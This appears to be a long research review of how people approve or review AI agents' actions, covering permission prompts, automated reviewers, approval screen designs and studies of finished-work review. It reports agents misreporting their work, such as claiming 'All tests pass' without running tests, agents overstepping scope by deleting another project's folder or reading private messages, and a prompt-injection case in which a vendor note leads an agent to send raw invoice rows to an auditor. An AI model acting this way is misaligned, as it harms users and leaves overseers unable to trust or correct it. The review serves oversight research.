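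Anthropic did not publish the commands or the share of harmless prompts that testers refused. It calls the participants professional testers in its article and "paid developers" in a chart caption, and in neither place says how much they had used coding agents. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that performed very well, and ran the experiment to support making it the default. Anthropic's count is probably right, but the choice of commands affects how well both people and software perform.

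In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers through the same automated reviewer. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had already authorised, and the reviewer stopped six of them (2.1%). In one session, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project. The reviewer allowed this because it treated the deletion as an ordinary operation on local files.

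The researchers were testing a rival system, which caught 95.5% of these actions under their own definition of what the user had authorised. They acknowledge that Anthropic designed its reviewer to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves, which most of the 291 were not. The 89% figure therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands, as does the testers' 13.6%. People might do even worse with actions that look routine.

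### The fall in refusals during a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognise. Anthropic concludes that people did worse as sessions got longer.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start, since someone who approves without reading gets through prompts faster. Suppose that, no matter how long they have been working, 60% of testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and the other 40% refuse 5%. Together, they refuse 17%. If only the hasty testers reach a fiftieth prompt, the rate drops to 5% there without anyone becoming less careful.

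A changing mix of people can also hide a decline. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) gives an example from a social media feed. Across all the data, people seem to spend more time on each item as a session goes on, but among sessions of the same length, they spend less. If the testers with long sessions were more careful, attention in the experiment may have fallen by more than the observed 12 points.

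Comparing sessions of equal length can reduce this problem. The developer of a browser game did this in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Among players who got through the same number of commands, the share of threats they missed fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. Hasty players lasting longer can't explain this pattern, but players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out. The average run was also short, at about ten commands.

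Habituation probably explains part of the fall in refusals in the tester experiment too, since students in the app-store study refused fewer risky apps after three weeks of warnings. But repetition within a session can explain only a small part of the approvals. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Most of those who approved did so for some other reason, unless they were already used to such prompts before the session.

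### What people catch when they expect threats

The browser game suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one. scalex.dev collected 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players about them. Players missed about a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the disk.

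Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. This result is only roughly comparable with the game's, because the game used different commands and different people, and anyone could play. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the testers knew enough to refuse and weren't paying enough attention to do so.

Knowledge helped less with commands that looked routine. Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. Like `python3 setup.py`, it runs a script whose contents are not in the command. The contents of the `analyze` script were on the screen just above the prompt and showed that it would send data to an outside address. Players missed 52.5% of attacks across three commands of this kind, compared with 28.4% of the other attacks that stole data or ran hidden code.

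Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of the time a command that clears old build files, perhaps because it begins with the same letters as the command that wipes a disk. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Without the harmless commands, a player who refused everything would have counted as a perfect reviewer.

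### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains an attacker's instructions. Following them, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
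3. The agent asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename is ordinary. A reviewer who checks each part of the request will find nothing wrong. But sending the file would give the auditor the detailed rows that the user wanted to withhold. To notice this, the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from and compare them with the original instruction.

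In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. After two practice rounds, every participant made 12 decisions about email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the proposals were harmful, so each screen was tested with 120 harmful and 120 harmless proposals.

| Screen | What it displayed | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Comprehension | Median time |
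|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the precise details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's original instruction and all the earlier steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | The same facts as the log, arranged around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

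In the invoice case, the fourth screen quotes the user's instruction at the top. Text just above the buttons explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The screen also highlights the two earlier steps that support this explanation, which the reviewer can open. It does not state that sending the file would break the instruction, so the reviewer has to judge that.

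Google's tests of the Chrome warning measured understanding and behaviour in different people. This study measured both in the same participants, and on average they improved together. The averages don't show how far the people who understood a request were also the ones who decided correctly. But with the plain prompt, participants made the right decision more often (68.3%) than they passed the comprehension test (57.1%), so at least some of the right decisions came from participants who failed the test.

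The percentages fit one comprehension score per decision. If the researchers scored comprehension that way, participants using the plain prompt failed to understand 103 of the 240 proposals. They refused only 64, so they approved at least 39 proposals they had not understood (22% of their 176 approvals), and possibly as many as 103. With the consequence statement, participants failed to understand 44 proposals and refused 108, so they may have understood everything they approved, though the figures don't show that they did.

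The plain screens may have looked better in this study than they would in practice. For the last two screens, the paper reports that 80 of the 120 harmful proposals were like the invoice case, where nobody could recognise the harm from the final action alone. If the mix was the same for the exact-action screen, at least 28 of the 68 harmful proposals that participants refused there were of this kind. They would then have refused at least 35% of these 80 proposals, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. The wording of the harmful scenarios may have hinted at the harm, and a real attacker would try to avoid such clues.

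### More information and better arrangement

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the plain prompt and the chronological log, approvals of harmful actions fell by 22.5 percentage points and comprehension rose by 19.6 points. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 35 points for the fall in approvals. The uncertainty is greater than this because each participant made several decisions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

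The log and the consequence statement contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how those facts are arranged. Participants approved 39 harmful proposals with the log and 29 with the statement. After adjusting for task type, task length and decision order, the statement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have made no difference to these decisions.

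The estimate for comprehension is just as uncertain, with a gain of 5.1 points and an interval from −4.1 to 14.8. Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the statement, and the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, so a result this marginal is weak evidence. They also don't say whether they assigned participants to the screens at random. If they did not, some of the differences could be due to which people used which screen.

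The consequence statement had no apparent advantage when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with either screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

A person who relies on a summary also needs it to be correct. The researchers gave participants only accurate statements, but in a separate test, the software that produces the statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A confident but incomplete summary could persuade someone to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned, but the researchers have not tested this yet.

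They avoid one source of error by building the statement from a record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. This seems wise, since *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them.

### The value of an approval on each screen

The four-screen study reports approval rates for both harmful and harmless proposals, so readers can calculate the likelihood ratio of an approval directly. The next table also gives separate measures of participants' ability to tell the two kinds apart (d′) and their reluctance to refuse (c). The last column applies each ratio to an agent whose proposals are harmful 1% of the time.

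| Screen | Likelihood ratio of an approval | d′ | c | Harmful share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.67 | 1.26 | 0.75 | 0.60% |
| Exact action | 2.08 | 1.45 | 0.56 | 0.48% |
| Chronological log | 2.69 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.37% |
| Consequence statement | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.28% |

People using the richer screens were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones and more willing to refuse. Both changes made their approvals more informative. If participants with the plain prompt had been as willing to refuse as those with the consequence statement, but no better at recognising harm, the ratio would have risen from 1.67 to about 2.4. Better recognition alone would have raised it to about 2.1. The difference between 2.69 and 3.55 is uncertain for the same reason as the difference in harmful approvals.

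On every screen, participants were between 5.4 and 5.7 times as likely to refuse a harmful proposal as a harmless one, so refusals were about equally informative across screens. The richer screens increased both kinds of refusal by roughly the same proportion.

For Claude Code, dividing the 97% approval rate in ordinary use by the testers' 86.4% approval rate for dangerous commands gives a rough ratio of 1.12. The two rates come from different people doing different work, and the calculation assumes that almost all prompts in ordinary use are harmless. The ceiling of 1.16 avoids these problems because it comes from the tester experiment alone, but it applies to ordinary users only if they behave like the testers.

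The gap between 1.12 and 1.67 doesn't show that Claude Code's dialog is worse than the plain prompt in the four-screen study. The volunteers only had to judge proposals, half of which were harmful, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and saw one planted command in a session.

The difference in the rate of harm matters because people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, as Caruso and colleagues found in visual search. If the same happens with approvals, the ratios from the four-screen study are too high for everyday use. For example, the consequence statement gave a d′ of 1.77. Someone with that d′ who was as reluctant to refuse as the Claude Code figures imply would have a ratio of only about 1.4.

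The richer screens also have drawbacks that matter more when harm is rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and people respond at the rates in the study. Replacing the plain prompt with the consequence statement would stop about three more harmful actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones. Based on the median times, each decision would take about 17 seconds longer, adding nearly five hours in total. That is about an hour and a half for each additional harmful action stopped.

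## Experiments in which people review an agent's steps or finished work

Someone who answers a permission prompt judges one action before it happens, while someone who reviews finished work judges the combined result of many actions, often starting from the agent's own summary. The reviewer can see the outcome, which the `setup.py` prompt does not show, but has far more to examine, and an error may leave no sign in any of it. The reviewer may then have to produce the evidence, for example by running the code on a case nobody has tried.

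Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its final message covers. In 5,115 coding sessions with real developers, agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in the final message. On average, the claims referred to about one action in eleven. This figure understates how much a good summary can convey, because the researchers matched each claim with at most one action, so a sentence about three edited files would count only once.

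A claim can also be unsupported. In one case the researchers checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and searches. They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of its actual actions. Such a message might reassure someone who had approved the plan, even though the agent had done something else. But the comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading or writing a file, and the study didn't test how people respond to these messages.

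### From an extra check to a corrected error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed reviewers through each stage of finding an error. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks that participants had to pass before submitting the work. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, an error that those checks did not reveal.

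Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. The researchers obtained usable outcomes for 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What participants did | Tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required ones | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 56% |
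| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Corrected it | 26 | 37% |

Participants corrected two more defects another way, at least one by reading the code directly, bringing the total to 28 (39%). They handed over faulty code in the other 43 tasks. Even if they had accepted every correct solution, they would have been at most 1.65 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a faulty one.

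The billing task shows how someone can check the code and still miss the error. The function had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a participant tried it with a few small amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
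| A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the refund test exposes the defect. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code might not reveal it. The cancellation test covers a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it. To choose the right test, a participant has to think about what the function should do with each kind of entry.

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants did not examine any particular risk. They relied on the required checks alone in six and made only generic extra checks in 23. In five more, they tested for a plausible problem that the code didn't have. In another five, they had evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so a faulty result does not always mean that the reviewer failed to understand the problem.

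Some participants also delegated the checking to the agent. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. This generates a lot of activity but helps only if the person knows what the tests leave out. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this, and found that the code failed.

Participants made an extra check in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they corrected rose from 28% to 51%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. An observer who only counted checks would have missed the improvement, because the count shows that reviewers tried to check something but not whether the check could have exposed the error or whether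 the reviewer understood the result.

The 39% success rate applies only to these six defects. Participants corrected nine of 12 in the billing task but only one of 12 in a timetable task, where one wrong symbol made the code merge back-to-back classes. Success also rose with skill. Beginners corrected 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

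### Scrutiny after a visible failure

Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure prompts people to scrutinise the agent's work, and that one success may be enough to restore their trust.

The groups were very small. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six, so a few weaker programmers among the six could account for much of the difference. A second success among the 11 tasks would also make the difference non-significant on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. There may have been a second success, because the two groups add up to 13 corrected defects, while the paper's overall rate after a visible failure, 40% of 35 tasks, implies 14.

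Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% versus 39%). The researchers call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive. If the effect is real, a developer who catches one bad command would soon relax again, because most of the agent's later proposals would be harmless.

### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Reviewers can test finished code, but they can check many other agent answers only by retracing the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and gives the user a record of its steps, called a trace, with explanations and screenshots.

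In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In a simpler task, the agent reported adding three items to an online shopping cart, and the participant believed it although the cart contained only two.

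Some participants noticed errors and accepted them anyway. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes they wanted, and decided that five were good enough. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and chose to trust it anyway. An observer who saw only that they accepted the results could not tell that they knew about the problems.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants noticed a wrong answer in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, so task difficulty could explain some of the difference.

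Many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical, or that they would have done something similar. For the aquarium question, a sensible process would be to find the ticket prices, find the price of a pass, and compare the totals. An agent could follow all these steps and still get the wrong answer by guessing a price. Someone who checks only whether the steps make sense would approve that answer as well as a correct one.

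People can notice a missing step by comparing the agent's process with how they would do the task themselves. One participant realised that the agent had never checked whether the people reviewing a hike had taken children, although the task required this check. But the comparison can't show whether the agent carried out a step correctly, and neither can approving a plan.

### Clearer displays

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. A reviewer could click on a requirement and go straight to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the original display and half with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

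| Result | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they stopped rejecting correct answers.

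The researchers report these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. It was −0.65 for the time taken to catch an error (95% interval −1.54 to 0.12), 0.18 for accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94) and 0.85 for confidence when participants missed an error (0.01 to 1.88). The intervals are wide because there were so few participants. Those for time and accuracy include zero, so the interface may have had no effect on either. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display.

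The interface's green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the list of requirements by hand but followed the agent's account, so reviewers saw a tick beside a requirement even when the agent had incorrectly claimed to have met it. The consequence statements in the four-screen experiment did not rely on the agent's account in this way.

A different display did help people understand the agent's work. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to review completed office tasks, such as screening job applications. Each person tried both an ordinary chat window with a list of completed steps and a version where they could also open a diagram of the agent's work and inspect the inputs and outputs of each step.

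Participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the diagram and 78% without it. They correctly answered 82% of questions about the process with the diagram and 57% without it. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 reviews with the diagram, compared with 7 of 23 with the chat window alone. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the request, the diagram and the output.

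These results are more encouraging than those for the Microsoft flowchart, possibly because the errors were different. In one task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet but added all of them, a mistake that someone could spot by following the data from step to step. But every task participants reviewed contained an error. A person who rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the study can't show whether the diagram made people better at telling good work from bad or just more suspicious.

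Even with the diagram, participants misjudged the outcome in eight of 23 reviews. They could know most of what an agent did without realising that it had done the wrong thing. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a new display raised the accuracy of eight people from 80% to 93%, but they were looking up facts in agent traces rather than looking for errors, so the result doesn't show whether the display helps people notice an agent's mistakes.

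### Confidence as a guide to detection

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found an error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence that the final code met every requirement. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they had failed to correct the silent defect. Average confidence was almost the same whether they had succeeded or failed, and it remained unreliable in the second round, after participants had learned their first-round results.

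Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same pattern with a narrower task. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a short statement that a program can check automatically, such as "the list this function returns is sorted". The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.45. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong.

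Adding a plain-language comment to an assertion did not improve accuracy. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99), but less accurate than with a complete comment.

A reviewer's confidence probably fails as a guide because it depends on the problems they have noticed. Someone who has missed a silent defect has no reason to doubt the code, and the passed checks give them a reason to trust it. With Microsoft's new interface, participants were more confident when they missed an error (4.8 out of 7) than when they caught one (4.2). A confident approval shows that the reviewer has few doubts, but they could have few doubts even after a poor review.

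Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 16 participants corrected one silent defect and missed the other. They rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded, on a five-point scale. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may have convinced them they had been thorough. The ratings also didn't help compare people, since someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more.

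### Time, gaze and bodily signals

Time on task separated success from failure much better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing and retesting the code after they found the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped in the other cases.

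The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues avoids this problem because the programmers did not have to fix anything. They took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a bad assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. This suggests that finding an error does take extra effort, but the difference is much smaller. In the third Microsoft study, the times differed little. Participants spent 271 seconds on the errors they caught and 252 on those they missed with the original display, and 230 and 234 seconds with the new interface. The five-minute limit may have hidden a larger difference.

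Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded typing, eye movements, heart rate and breathing. When participants corrected a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so careful review could look like inattention if only keystrokes and clicks are counted.

Eye movements did not reliably indicate success. Participants overall made fewer fixations per minute when they corrected the defect than when they missed it, but the 16 who corrected one defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones, or tasks with a defect from tasks without one. These measurements were averaged over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone noticed a problem.

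Very quick approval of a long piece of work is good evidence that the person did not read it all. Slow approval is weaker evidence that they understood it, because people also spend time confused or checking the wrong thing. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where 11 of 12 missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where 9 of 12 corrected the defect.

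## Experiments on the order of checks

In most of the experiments so far, a person was the only check on the agent. In real products, a standing rule, an automated reviewer and a person may all check an action before it runs, and the person may already have approved a plan that includes it. The order of these checks affects which actions the person sees, what they believe when they see them, and how much of the work they can still change.

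### Rules or automated screening before the person

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel to the airport and evening planning. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language, so participants did not have to interpret shell commands.

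One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 saw only the 10 actions that a language model had declined to approve on its own, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first wrote four standing rules, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then saw prompts only for actions covered by an "ask" rule.

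| Result | Person judged every action | Model screened first | Person wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved at a prompt | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach that ran, with or without a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who judged every action approved 94.1% of the required ones, so the likelihood ratio of their approvals was about 2.3 (94.1 ÷ 40.3). The ratio for the group that wrote rules could have been at most 1.5, even if they had approved every required action they were asked about.

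People in this study may have understood the overreach they approved. A person who agreed to "Read your private messages" probably knew what would happen, and some of the unrequested help may have been welcome. For example, 88% of the people who judged every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and so did all 31 rule-writers who were asked. Without the phone call, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the call doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

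Yan had told the group with automated screening that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so every prompt was a mild warning. Seven of their 10 prompts were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who judged everything. The screening group still refused slightly less of the overreach, although research on rare targets suggests that people refuse more readily when bad proposals are common. The difference of about six percentage points could easily be chance, but there is no sign that screening made people more careful. The model flagged every case of overreach, but people made the final decision and let nearly half of those actions run.

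### Why most rules said "ask"

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". One reason "ask" was so common is that the categories were broad, and three of the four mixed required actions with overreach. For example, someone who forbade all spending would have lost the ride to the airport, and someone who allowed it would have paid for the lounge pass.

The fourth, private information, contained only overreach, so a "never" rule would have had no downside. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" there too. They didn't know in advance what would come up that day, and may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open.

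Some people also seemed reluctant to commit to a view they already held. Before the simulated day, participants answered two example questions about each category. In 22 cases, a person answered both with "do it automatically" or both with "never". They wrote the matching rule in only 11 of those cases, and in 10 of the other 11 they wrote an "ask" rule instead. Their views could also change once the prompt arrived. When an "ask" rule prompted people about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved it 24 times out of 56.

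The 66.8% approval rate depends on these choices. It covers only actions that a person's own rule sent back to them, so it leaves out 31 cases of overreach that a "never" rule blocked and 15 cases that ran under an "allow" rule. The people who wrote "never" rules were probably the most likely to refuse, so leaving out the blocked cases makes the group look more permissive. But if the rule-writers had refused all 46 missing actions, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. That is 14 points more than the people who judged everything, so the missing cases can't account for the whole difference.

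The groups may also have contained different kinds of people. Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, who make up 19 of its 35 members. In the original random sample, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged everything (95% interval 10 to 40), so the later recruits did not create the gap. However, that sample had only 16 rule-writers, against 34 and 44 people in the other groups, and equal random assignment would seldom produce such a small group. Some people may have quit when they reached the rules, and those who stayed may have been more inclined to go along with the assistant.

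If writing rules did make people more permissive, the study doesn't show why, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Perhaps someone who has told an assistant to ask first takes each prompt as a sign that the assistant is behaving well. Haste seems a less likely cause, because the rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who judged everything. However, the rule-writers' prompts left out some of the easiest decisions.

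The study also has a single author and covers one simulated day, and its comparison of approval rates was exploratory. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers still blocked reliably less overreach than the people who judged everything, but the difference from the group with automated screening was no longer reliable. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so asking users whether they felt in control would not have revealed the difference in what they let through.

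### What a person adds after automated review

A product can also work the other way round and ask a person to check what an automated reviewer has already allowed. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers gives a rough idea of how much this would help, because the reviewer separately judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. The published counts are enough to fill in a table of both decisions:

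| Dangerous commands | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of these (5.2%). Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the commands the reviewer missed, or about 16. They refused fewer, and the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more routine. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore underestimate its overall risk.

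Under these conditions, an observer learns very little from an approval that follows automated review. Even if the testers had approved every harmless command, the likelihood ratio of their approval would be at most 1.05. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the automated reviewer lets through all of the harmless ones and 11 of the dangerous ones. At the testers' rate of refusal, a person who checked the remaining actions would answer about 17,000 prompts for each dangerous action they stopped, compared with about 735 without the automated reviewer.

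The testers did not know about any earlier check, and people who know that software has already approved a command may read it less carefully. Dangerous commands would also be much rarer after screening, which could make people less ready to refuse. Both effects would reduce the number of extra catches below six. The sample was also only 116 commands, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

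Giving the person the final say over blocked commands could do more harm. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If the reviewer had referred all its blocks to them and they had answered the same way, only 137 dangerous commands would have been stopped. A warning on the prompt might help, but Yan's participants knew that the software had singled out their prompts and still approved nearly half of the overreach.

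In Claude Code, when the automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The user therefore takes over just after the reviewer has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as dangerous. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve the most serious category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave automated review or run the command personally.

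### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A permission prompt shows people the agent's proposal before they have thought about what the agent should do next. Anchoring is the tendency of early information to pull later judgements towards it. Researchers have tested whether people resist wrong advice from an AI system better if they form their own view first. The experiments did not use permission prompts, but they address the same problem of people agreeing too easily.

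In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to make meals healthier. Each person looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it proposed replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The researchers mostly report these three designs together:

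| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that prompted thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced the damage from bad advice, but people who received bad advice still did much worse than they would have with none. Overall success was almost the same with immediate suggestions (56%) as with the three designs (57%), because the designs also made people slightly less likely to follow good advice. These averages imply that people followed about 72% of correct suggestions when they saw them immediately and 67% with the other designs. The likelihood ratio of agreeing with the AI would then have risen from roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

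This benefit can't be attributed to order alone, because the researchers found no significant difference between deciding before seeing the suggestion, waiting for it and asking for it. Anything that interrupts a quick approval may have the same effect. Most participants were also unfamiliar with the task and had no professional routine to rely on.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. Eleven saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before the estimates appeared, and could then revise it.

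The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its estimates from the start, and on 89% when they judged first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they had judged first.

The flag itself seemed to affect what radiologists reported. It appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so the researchers compared findings just above and just below that threshold. Radiologists who could see the AI's estimates from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below. Those who assessed the X-rays before seeing the estimates reported 40% and 25%. Some of the gap probably reflects real differences between the X-rays, but it was nearly twice as large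 for radiologists who saw the flag before deciding.

People who went first hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than either group (94%, against 91% and 90%), so ignoring it was often a mistake. The researchers looked separately at findings where experts seldom disagree and the right answer is most certain:

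| Share of diagnoses that were correct | AI visible from the start | Radiologist judged first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreeing with the AI | 2.5 | 2.8 |

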